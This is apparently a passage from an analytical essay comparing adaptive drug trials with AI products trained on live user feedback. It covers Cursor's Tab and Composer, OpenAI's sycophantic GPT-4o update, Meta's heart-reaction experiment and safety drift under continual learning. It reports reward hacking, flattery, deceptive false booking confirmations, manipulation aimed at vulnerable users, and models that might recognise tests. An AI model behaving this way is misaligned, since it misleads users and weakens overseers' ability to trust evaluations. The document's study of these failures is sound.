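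A running constraint is strict if it excludes a treatment until there is good evidence that the treatment is tolerable, and lenient if it includes the treatment until there is good evidence that it isn't. SEEDA uses a lenient constraint, so it comes close to adapting first and finding out about toxicity afterwards. Only a strict constraint preserves the point of Rosenberger's principle.

### What regulators expect

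The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry to write common guidelines, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive designs for public comment in June 2025. The draft is available as the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It still appears to be a draft in December 2026, since the European Medicines Agency's page, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, still includes a request for comments on one of the guideline's topics.

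The draft mainly concerns confirmatory trials, the large studies that establish whether a treatment works. It expects a stepwise programme in which earlier trials have explored a range of doses, and says an adaptive design should generally not replace a proper dose-ranging trial. It also limits how early researchers should analyse results to decide whether to stop a trial, because one that ends too soon may have too few patients, or too little follow-up, to assess safety.

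The section on response-adaptive allocation doesn't require a treatment to have low toxicity before the method is used. It does warn that shifting allocation according to benefit alone could leave too few patients on a treatment that is somewhat less effective but has a better balance of benefit and risk, so researchers would lack the evidence to choose that treatment. The warning applies even after a good phase I study, because it concerns what researchers can still learn about safety once allocation has started to shift.

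Drug companies and European industry groups praised the ICH E20 guideline overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs, arguing that this would take more effort than justifying a conventional trial (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

The draft also allows for human judgement. In one example, a trial plans to choose between two doses based on how well they work. If both work about equally well but the higher dose raises an unexpected safety concern, the independent committee monitoring the trial should be able to depart from the planned rule. The FDA text gives more freedom in early dose-escalation trials, where a protocol may set out general principles instead of an exact rule. Researchers can then consider side effects that don't meet the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, which a model built only on that definition would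 ignore.

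## How do AI products learn from their users, and what harm has followed?

Adaptive trials learn from a few hundred patients over months or years. Engineers at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have described updating the models behind two products, Tab and Composer, several times a day based on how programmers used them. OpenAI has described a ChatGPT update that went wrong after the company added users' ratings to the training.

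### Cursor Tab

Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The engineers wanted it to make fewer unwanted suggestions, which distract programmers.

To do this, they turned users' responses into a reward. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

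0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether Tab can jump to other places in the code.

Training then runs in a cycle:

1. Cursor releases a version of Tab, whose suggestions vary somewhat at random.
2. The company records which suggestions users accept and which they reject.
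3. An algorithm adjusts the weights, making suggestions that earned a high reward more likely and those that earned a low reward less likely.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted version and collects new data from it.

The engineers can't keep reusing the old data, because the algorithm improves each version using that version's own suggestions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive in that time.

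The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing them fewer that they didn't want, as the engineers intended. But the reward depends on whether a programmer accepts the code, a decision made within seconds, and not on whether the code later turns out to be faulty. The main protection against faulty code is that a programmer sees each suggestion before accepting it.

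### Composer

Composer is a coding agent with more freedom than Tab. It carries out requests by reading and editing files and running commands. Most of its training happens before release, in simulated coding sessions. Engineers can simulate a computer accurately, but simulating its user is much harder, so in March 2026 Cursor described a way to continue training Composer on real users.

Each cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. It starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software converts the users' responses into reward signals. The engineers use these to calculate new weights, then test the new version and release it if it shows no significant decline.

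Part of the reward comes from the edits Composer makes. The engineers track how often an edit stays in the user's code and how often the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message, but they don't list every user response that counts toward the reward. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault found the following week would normally come too late to affect the reward.

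Cursor's tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the typical task has a short, vague description and requires changes to about 181 lines of code. The company scores the results for correctness, code quality, efficiency and how the agent behaves towards the user. It separately tests whether the agent handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, copes with interruptions and leaves code alone when the user has only asked a question. None of these tests specifically checks for security flaws, so a version that introduced more of them could still pass.

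Live training improved Composer 1.5 on the measures Cursor chose. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%.

Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward, a problem known as reward hacking. The first was that Cursor discarded any example in which Composer gave an invalid instruction to the tools it uses to read files and run commands, so these examples earned neither a reward nor a penalty. When Composer was likely to fail a task, an invalid instruction let it avoid the penalty that a valid attempt would usually earn. Training therefore made invalid instructions more common on difficult tasks. The engineers fixed this by counting them as failures, but don't explain how they noticed the problem.

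This resembles Tab's scoring, where showing nothing earns 0, which is better than the score for showing a suggestion that users will probably reject. The engineers intended that result in Tab but not in Composer.

The second flaw led Composer to ask needless questions instead of editing. It could be penalised for a risky edit but not for a question, which contained no code. Some questions were useful, because requests are often ambiguous, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The engineers noticed the rate of edits falling while they monitored the live system, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. Jackson and colleagues say that without a fix it falls steeply.

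A test that compares each version with the one before can miss a gradual change like this. If every version made edits 1% less often than its predecessor, no single comparison would look alarming. But with an update every five hours, the rate would fall by more than a quarter in a week.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely, because a flaw anywhere in the collection or scoring of data can affect what the model learns. They argue that it also makes reward hacking easier to detect, because real users are trying to get something done and respond badly when the model doesn't help, whereas a model that games the reward in a simulation just gets a higher score. The point about detection is a good one for faults that users notice, such as an agent asking a programmer a pointless question, but the programmer may overlook a security flaw. The two published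 faults were easy to notice and apparently did little worse than waste people's time.

Keeping training away from users doesn't prevent reward hacking either. For Composer 2.5, a later version, Cursor created artificial tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to rebuild it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model solved one such task by finding a leftover file that still contained part of the deleted code. Engineers found this with automated monitoring, and because it happened in simulation, no user had been exposed to the behaviour.

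### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's case involved far more people, and their conversations were often personal. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, when 500 million people used the chatbot each week. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since releasing it in May 2024, a much slower cycle than Cursor's.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what happened. During training, the company scored GPT-4o's responses using several reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and trained it on fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main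 reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company then put the new version through its usual checks:

- **Offline tests**, which run the model on fixed sets of questions before any user sees it, gave generally good results, including on behaviour.
- **Safety tests** dealt mostly with people who try to misuse the model, and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Hands-on testing** by experienced staff produced some unease. Several testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody formally reported flattery as a problem.
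- **An A/B test** on a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.

The update had good test results, but OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back because of its testers' impressions. It chose to release the update, and the rollout ran from 24 to 25 April 2025.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning its responses were geared towards pleasing users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without changing the model's weights. On 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

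OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update had harmed, or how badly. It did acknowledge a possible danger to users' mental health, and said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The user ratings were only one of several suspected causes of the flattery. Stored memories of a user had made it worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

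OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions before release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

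### What would a gate have caught?

A rule requiring favourable evidence before release would have allowed this update, because most of the evidence OpenAI had gathered was favourable. None of the formal tests measured the harm that occurred.

The A/B test was especially unlikely to reveal it. One of its measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just used the same kind of ratings as a reward signal. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whatever else has changed. Similarly, if the leukaemia researchers had shifted patients towards the treatment with the most remissions, counting remissions again would not have shown whether that treatment was safe.

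A gate with a specific test for sycophancy would have had a better chance of catching the problem. The harm was foreseeable, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. They were also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the release process. The change was broad enough that ordinary users noticed it within days, so even a fairly crude test might have detected it.

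It is less clear whether a longer trial with a small group would have helped. People might have tired of the flattery after a few weeks, and measures of long-term satisfaction would have shown this. But if OpenAI had kept asking only whether users liked the model, more time and more users could have strengthened the company's mistaken belief that the model was good.

The only warning came from OpenAI's human testers, who said the model seemed "slightly off". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, says the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That criticism is fair in hindsight, although the testers' complaint was vague and several results were favourable. The drug regulators' draft guideline on adaptive trials allows for this kind of human judgement when an unexpected safety problem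 appears.

OpenAI could go back to a single earlier model that people had used for weeks. Cursor would lose this advantage with every update unless it kept old versions.

### Manipulation in simulated conversations

Several months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on users' approval could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to other language models playing users, which rated each conversation positive or negative. They trained the model on these ratings, ran new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

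The researchers generated 128,000 opening situations, in four settings:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rates the chatbot more highly if it encourages them. After training, the model encouraged violence, theft and drug use.
- **Booking.** A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see this. The trained model gave false confirmations or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
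- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- **Politics.** A user's question reveals a political opinion. The model became more willing to agree, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training. They also appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times as large.

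At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. The researchers therefore reduced the share of such users, whom they call gameable. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful answers, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

Training leads to this result because a model that treats the two groups differently gets high ratings from both, which gives it the highest average reward. A model that encouraged everyone's harmful impulses would get poor ratings from the 98%, while one that gave everyone good advice would miss some positive ratings from the 2%.

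A model that does this kind of harm could pass every check that OpenAI used in April 2025. An A/B test would favour the harmful version, because gameable users would rate it higher and nobody else would see a difference. Staff trying it out would probably receive good advice. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and found that even the most harmful models often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. A test can detect the behaviour only if it includes the cues that set it off, and someone who has not seen the training conversations may not know what they are.

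The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped giving false confirmations and began discouraging users from booking, which was harder to detect. The filter could recognise obvious encouragement of drug use but often missed advice that misled by omission.

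Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked the model to reason privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful answers, and they admit that the advice setting was unrealistic because its users had a good experience whenever they chose the harmful action. The results therefore show what training will do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can tell who they are, but not how many real users reward such answers. Still, the 2% result makes it fairly easy for a product to have enough of these users, since one with 500 million weekly users would need only 10 million.

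### Meta's test on real users

About six months after that study, a team at Meta published an experiment on real users, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The feedback was the Love reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. About one message in 1,000 receives one. The team chose it because it was easy to interpret and because people who used it more were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

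The team trained a small model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward signal. Two other signals, for helpfulness and safety, came from paid annotators' judgements. The team then trained three versions of a larger chatbot, which differed only in how much weight the hearts received, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

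| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts was real but small in absolute terms, at about 280 more per million responses in the aggressive version. The helpfulness scores came from tests outside the live experiment. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues nevertheless say in their summary of the results that training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety. That description is generous for the aggressive version, whose helpfulness score fell 16%, but more reasonable for the moderate version.

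The goodbyes were another case of reward hacking. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the chatbot began saying goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. In one case, it repeatedly said goodbye while the user typed gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The team reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the rate of goodbyes had already almost tripled in the moderate one.

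Some of the other effects are more worrying than the goodbyes. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, so the model that predicted hearts sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. The team tried to filter out the examples that caused this, with little success, and relied on the separate safety signal to compensate. The model was also poor at telling true statements from false ones. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot trained to please them.

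The experiment confirmed with real users that a reward signal can rise while other qualities get worse. It didn't measure users' well-being, so it can't show whether anyone was harmed. It also shows a benefit of releasing several frozen versions to limited groups before choosing one, because the team could compare the effects and side effects of different weights before deciding how strongly to train on hearts.

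Han and colleagues suggest using the predictor to screen new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in the rate of hearts after release, so Meta could block a version that users would like less. They add that the predictor needs to be combined with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Used alone, it would have approved the aggressive version first.

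### Who updates released models from live use?

As of late 2026, the largest AI labs still appear to keep their models frozen between releases. They did so in January too, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted then that outsiders can't easily tell how often a company updates its models. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported early in the year that no lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* makes the same point about Anthropic's Claude.

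More recent sources suggest that little has changed. By September, the newsletter Gradient Flow had observed in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that a deployed system is often no better after 500 days than on its first. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital available by late October, the two researchers discuss a company they founded to build agents that learn continuously from experience. None of these sources is a survey of every lab, and a company could update a model without announcing it.

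xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has come closest to updating a general chatbot frequently. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that Grok 4.20 would receive weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback, according to *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on the blog of the vendor BASENOR. The website Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI releases a version, collects feedback, trains on it and runs an A/B test before the next release. Neither source makes clear whether users' ratings served directly as a reward signal or engineers read the complaints and decided what to fix.

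An earlier Grok release also depended on users' preferences. According to LexisNexis, xAI released Grok 4.1 to some users without announcement from 1 to 14 November 2025, and reported that they preferred it to the previous version 64.78% of the time. The new version gave longer and more emotional answers to emotional prompts. These answers don't show that it was sycophantic, but a preference test couldn't have ruled that out, for the same reason OpenAI's A/B test didn't.

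It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle alongside its named releases. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Composer 2.5 was still in service in November, according to a fault report on the monitoring site outages.live, but Cursor's description of that model's training mentions only artificial tasks, not live users. Cursor presents Grok 4.6, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division, as a named release trained on a wide range of simulated tasks, and Grok 4.7 followed the same pattern.

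Labs have practical reasons to stop models from learning after release. Goedecke, a software developer who writes about AI, argues that malicious users could teach a continuously learning model to misbehave, and that the effect might appear only later, once the model had access to something valuable such as a payment system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users provoked into posting racist messages in 2016, is still the usual cautionary example. Goedecke adds that what a model has learned from one customer can't easily be transferred to the next model, so a company that had trained its assistant for six months might lose the benefit when it upgraded.

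Live learning is attractive because users provide situations no developer could have invented. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes training deployed models on their own experience, without paid annotators or simulated tasks. It presents this as a virtuous circle in which wider deployment provides more to learn from. That gives developers a reason to release widely from the start, whereas staged release would restrict the number of users. Cursor's engineers found the reward from real sessions so noisy that they needed very large batches of data to make progress. A release limited to a thousand programmers would expose few people to harm, but the model might learn very little.

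## Does a safety result still hold once the system has gone on learning?

A drug's molecule stays the same after testing, so a toxicity study is still useful to a doctor who prescribes the drug five years later. A test of an AI system that keeps learning covers only one version, which may be in use for just a few hours. Once the developer lets the system start learning, even good evidence that it does little harm may soon apply only to a version that nobody uses any more.

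The most serious objection to applying the trial principle to feedback learning is that a safety result may no longer hold once the system has learned more. Researchers wait for toxicity results because they expect those results to remain true once patients' responses start to steer the trial. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that government institutes test AI models on a similar assumption. An institute's report is useful because the developer releases the same model that the institute tested. If the model then learns from its users, the report describes it less and less accurately. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025 and 2026), Chan makes the same point about the safety results that developers publish with each new model, and adds that the tests cost too much to repeat continually.

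### What might change?

When a neural network learns a new programming library, the weights that make it refuse to write malware also change, so ordinary learning can weaken refusals by accident.

The Oxford initiative illustrates this with a fictional coding assistant, CodeBot. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users reply that they are security professionals. Many of them are telling the truth, and they are happier when CodeBot then helps. After thousands of such exchanges, training on user satisfaction has made CodeBot more likely to give in, although nobody attacked it.

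CodeBot is a hypothetical example, but researchers have seen refusals weaken in the laboratory. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a small chatbot model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 ordinary examples of each. Their safety score, out of 100, combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The table gives the score after each subject for ordinary training and for their own method, which restricts how training can change the model's weights.

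| | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Restricted training | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the training used fixed sets of examples instead of users' feedback, so a current product might lose much less safety. But the score fell at every step, even though the examples were harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise treats the loss of safety as inherent in further training, so it can happen without bad data, though bad data can make it worse.

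Refusals can also weaken without any change to the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent save strategies from programming tasks and consult them later. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% before it had any saved strategies to 54.4% after three rounds of tasks. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't keep a test result valid if the system builds up a memory.

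Learning might also add dangerous abilities. In another of the Oxford scenarios, CodeBot discusses software flaws with security researchers for legitimate reasons and becomes better at exploiting them. Nobody has reported this in a released product. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that models already lose some of their safeguards and abilities during long conversations. They call similar failures "plausible" in systems that learn through memory or weights, because one-off training has had comparable side effects. When one developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, for example, the model began mentioning goblins more often. In other experiments, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made it misbehave more widely.

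The argument that a system's goals could shift is more speculative. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on an AI safety forum, argues that developers can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but can't choose the jobs users give a system after release. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and a system might pick up similar habits. The post also suggests that a system could think over conflicting goals, replace them with a simpler one and save the result. It supports this by argument and by comparison with human philosophers, and notes that several other researchers disagree.

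If many copies of a system share a memory, an unwanted goal could spread from one copy to the rest. This too is conjecture. In the nearest observed case, chatbot personas needed users' help to spread. Some persuaded users to start the same persona in other conversations and to post prompts that would help other people do the same.

The Oxford initiative also imagines a system that learns to recognise tests and behaves more cautiously during them. A drug can't do this, so even a remote possibility of it weakens the comparison with drug trials. But evidence on all these changes is limited because large language models mostly can't learn continually yet (*angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next post in the forum series).

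### How far can a test result slip?

A simple calculation shows how much protection an old test result gives. Let h be the share of cases in which the tested version does harm. Let d be the most that one update can change the system's outputs, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest change the update makes to the probability of any set of outputs, given the same inputs. The harmful outputs are one such set, so their probability can't rise by more than d. After one update, the harm rate is therefore at most

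h + d,

and after k updates it is at most

h + kd.

Suppose the tested version does harm in 0.01% of cases and each update changes the outputs by at most 0.05%. After 20 updates, the system could do harm in up to 1.01% of cases (0.01% + 20 × 0.05%). If it updates every five hours, it goes through 144 updates in 30 days, and the upper limit rises to 7.21%, or about one case in 14.

This is a worst case. The harm rate reaches the ceiling only if every update changes the outputs by the full 0.05%, every change turns a harmless output into a harmful one, and no update reverses an earlier one. Most changes will be unrelated to harm, and some will reduce it. If only 1% of the changes turned harmless outputs into harmful ones, and none did the reverse, the rate after 144 updates would be about 0.08%, which is still eight times the tested rate. The worst case is more plausible when the reward signal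 favours something harmful, because updates then tend to push in the same direction.

A developer can often get a lower ceiling on the harm rate by comparing the current version directly with the tested one. If their outputs differ by 0.3%, the harm rate is at most 0.31%, however many updates came between them. Comparing each version only with its predecessor can't establish this, because the changes could have added up or cancelled out.

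Total variation is hard to apply to free text. If an update made a chatbot start every answer with "Sure" instead of "Certainly", the distance between the two versions would be 100%, although the change might harm nobody. Developers can group outputs into broader categories to avoid this. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This would show whether a system had stopped declining requests it used to decline. However, the paper acknowledges that the measure can't detect a change in an answer's content. A coding assistant that began writing insecure code would show no drift, because it would still be answering.

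The calculation also assumes that users keep asking the same things. Suppose a coding assistant does harm in 0.01% of cases when its users are professionals, but in 1% of cases when they are beginners, who are less likely to spot its mistakes. If at first none of its users are beginners and later a tenth are, the overall harm rate rises to about 0.11%, even if the system is never updated. New users may also ask about subjects on which nobody has measured the effect of updates, so d may be too low.

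A safety result can stop holding even if the system has stopped learning. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes hospital software that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several of these systems underestimated the risk to patients with unusual symptoms, while a standard measure of their average performance stayed fairly stable. When a system learns from user feedback, changes in the system and in who uses it can reinforce each other. A system that becomes more agreeable may attract people who want agreement, and their ratings then train the next version.

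### Drugs change as well

Drugs are less fixed than the objection claims. Many modern drugs, including antibodies, come from living cells, and manufacturers regularly change the cells' food, the factory or the way they purify the product. *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* calls such changes inevitable. Regulators usually ask for laboratory comparisons of the drug before and after the change, rather than new trials of whether it works.

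The international guideline on these comparisons, ICH Q5E, allows the two products to differ. As *Macro- and Micro-Heterogeneity of Natural and Recombinant IgG Antibodies* quotes it, they must be "highly similar", and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any differences will do no harm.

AI developers would struggle to meet that second condition. Chemists can list and measure many of the properties that affect an antibody's safety, but nobody has a comparable list for a neural network. The Oxford initiative hopes researchers will learn to check whether the parts of a network responsible for refusals have survived an update, but says the tools for this don't exist yet.

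Even in medicine, a small change can cause harm that takes years to trace. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug, changed its stabilising ingredient. Some kidney patients who injected the drug under the skin later developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the body stops making red blood cells. According to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*, European authorities ruled out injecting Eprex under the skin for kidney patients in 2002, and investigators came to suspect the new ingredient.

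The harm was also rare. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives 0.2 to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years for Eprex between 1998 and 2003, compared with 0.06 to 0.2 for Epogen and Procrit, which had the same active ingredient. The original trials of Eprex could not have revealed this harm, because the version that probably caused it did not exist yet.

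Drugs and AI systems that keep learning therefore differ mainly in how often they change and how well people can predict the effects. A drug manufacturer may have months to compare two forms of a drug, while a developer that updates a model every five hours has much less time and understands less about what each change will do.

### Testing every version

A developer could treat each version as a new candidate and test it before anyone uses it. This would answer the objection, because users would use only versions that had passed. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this would be ideal but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often or learn separately from each user. Testing every version is realistic for a company that retrains its model every few months, but one that updates several times a day can run only quick tests, which may miss harms that are unusual or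 slow to appear.

Quality can decline over successive updates if each version has to match only the one before it. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it in diagnostic software, measuring accuracy by the share of ill people the software identified and the share of healthy people it cleared. A new version was acceptable if it improved on one measure and was no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

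Each version the simulated developer proposed lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points switched each time. Each proposal was acceptable under this rule, but every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates would lower both by 12.5. When Feng and colleagues compared each new version with every version approved before it, they controlled the decline and could still approve most of the real improvements.

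*A Three-Arm, Tiered Comparability Strategy Bridging Post-Approval Process Changes* describes a similar precaution by a drug manufacturer. After changing how it made a copy of the asthma drug Xolair, the manufacturer compared the new version with both the old one and Xolair itself.

Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the approval method's guarantees on error rates fail if either changes. The users of a popular product rarely stay the same for long.

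Repeated testing can also make a test less informative. Chan warns that a model may adapt to evaluations that developers run continually, especially if the results feed back into training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) gives a related example from a series of social chatbots. A scoring model trained on user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor more than 70% of the time, but people used the chatbot less when they received that version. Two reward signals also diverged sharply, a warning sign that the chatbot had adapted too closely to the traffic used to train the scoring model. The tests on real users measured engagement, though, so a version that was engaging but harmful could have passed.

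### Testing the learning procedure

The versions keep changing, but the procedure that produces them (the reward signal, the rule for updating the weights and any filters on the data) may stay the same. Evaluators could test this procedure instead of a single version. In the "sandboxes" that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose, a system learns from simulated users over many sessions, and evaluators regularly pause the learning to test the system. If three of 200 such runs produced an unacceptably harmful version, the evaluators could estimate that the procedure does so in about 1.5% of runs.

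In principle, this is the best answer to the objection, because it gives evaluators something fixed to study. Williams and colleagues ran a small test of this kind using simulated conversations. They showed, before any real person had used the chatbots, that training on user ratings could make them manipulative.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles. Learning may be chaotic, so that tiny differences in what users say lead to very different systems. It may also have several end states, some of which the simulated runs never reach. In both cases, a single bad run can prove that a danger exists, but good runs can't rule it out, however many there are. Drug trials can't rule out rare harms either, so this limit alone is not a reason to reject the method.

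A bigger problem may be that simulated users differ from real ones. Cursor began training on live users partly because it found them hard to simulate. A developer in that position can't rely on a simulation to show how the system will change among real users, so a sandbox may be most useful for ruling out bad procedures.

Another approach is to estimate from past training runs how often updates make a system worse, and plan the updates accordingly. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, limit the expected number of updates that lower average performance. If each update has a 2% chance of doing so, a limit of one allows 50 updates. The chances can be added like this even if the failures are related. In their analysis, a developer who wants a much smaller risk has to wait only a little longer between updates.

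However, their method assumes that releasing one version doesn't affect the data used to train later ones. Learning from user feedback breaks this assumption, because users respond to whichever version they have. The method also checks only whether average performance fell, so an update that helped most people and badly harmed a few would count as safe.

### Limiting drift

A developer can limit how much a system changes through learning instead of predicting how it will change. The Oxford initiative suggests requiring a released system to stay within a measured distance of the version that evaluators tested, and retesting it automatically if it moves too far.

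Guo and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can still learn when its drift is limited. After three subjects, their restricted model scored 61.4 on tests of those subjects, compared with 62.7 for the unrestricted one, and it kept far more of its safety score. That score still fell by about two points per subject.

Some methods offer a firmer guarantee. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate a region of weights within which a model is certain to meet a stated requirement. If an update keeps the weights inside that region, the model still meets the requirement, whatever data produced the update. The guarantee covers only that requirement, so someone first has to express the harm in a form a computer can check. This is easier for a classifier's loss of accuracy than for flattery or bad advice.

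A safety result may be more likely to hold if the system learns from feedback. Companies often use reinforcement learning for this, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its own outputs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than training on examples written in advance, because the model moved less far from its starting point. They measured this distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions.

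A small KL divergence is still weak evidence of safety. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and the loss of other abilities, so the divergence accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that loss. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of output can change by at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 allows the harm rate to rise by as much as 7 percentage points. Drift is more useful as a signal to check the system again.

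A developer who updates a system every few hours can test it thoroughly only occasionally. Between tests, the developer has to rely on an update procedure that behaved well in simulation and on a limit to how far the system can drift.

### Other differences between drugs and learning systems

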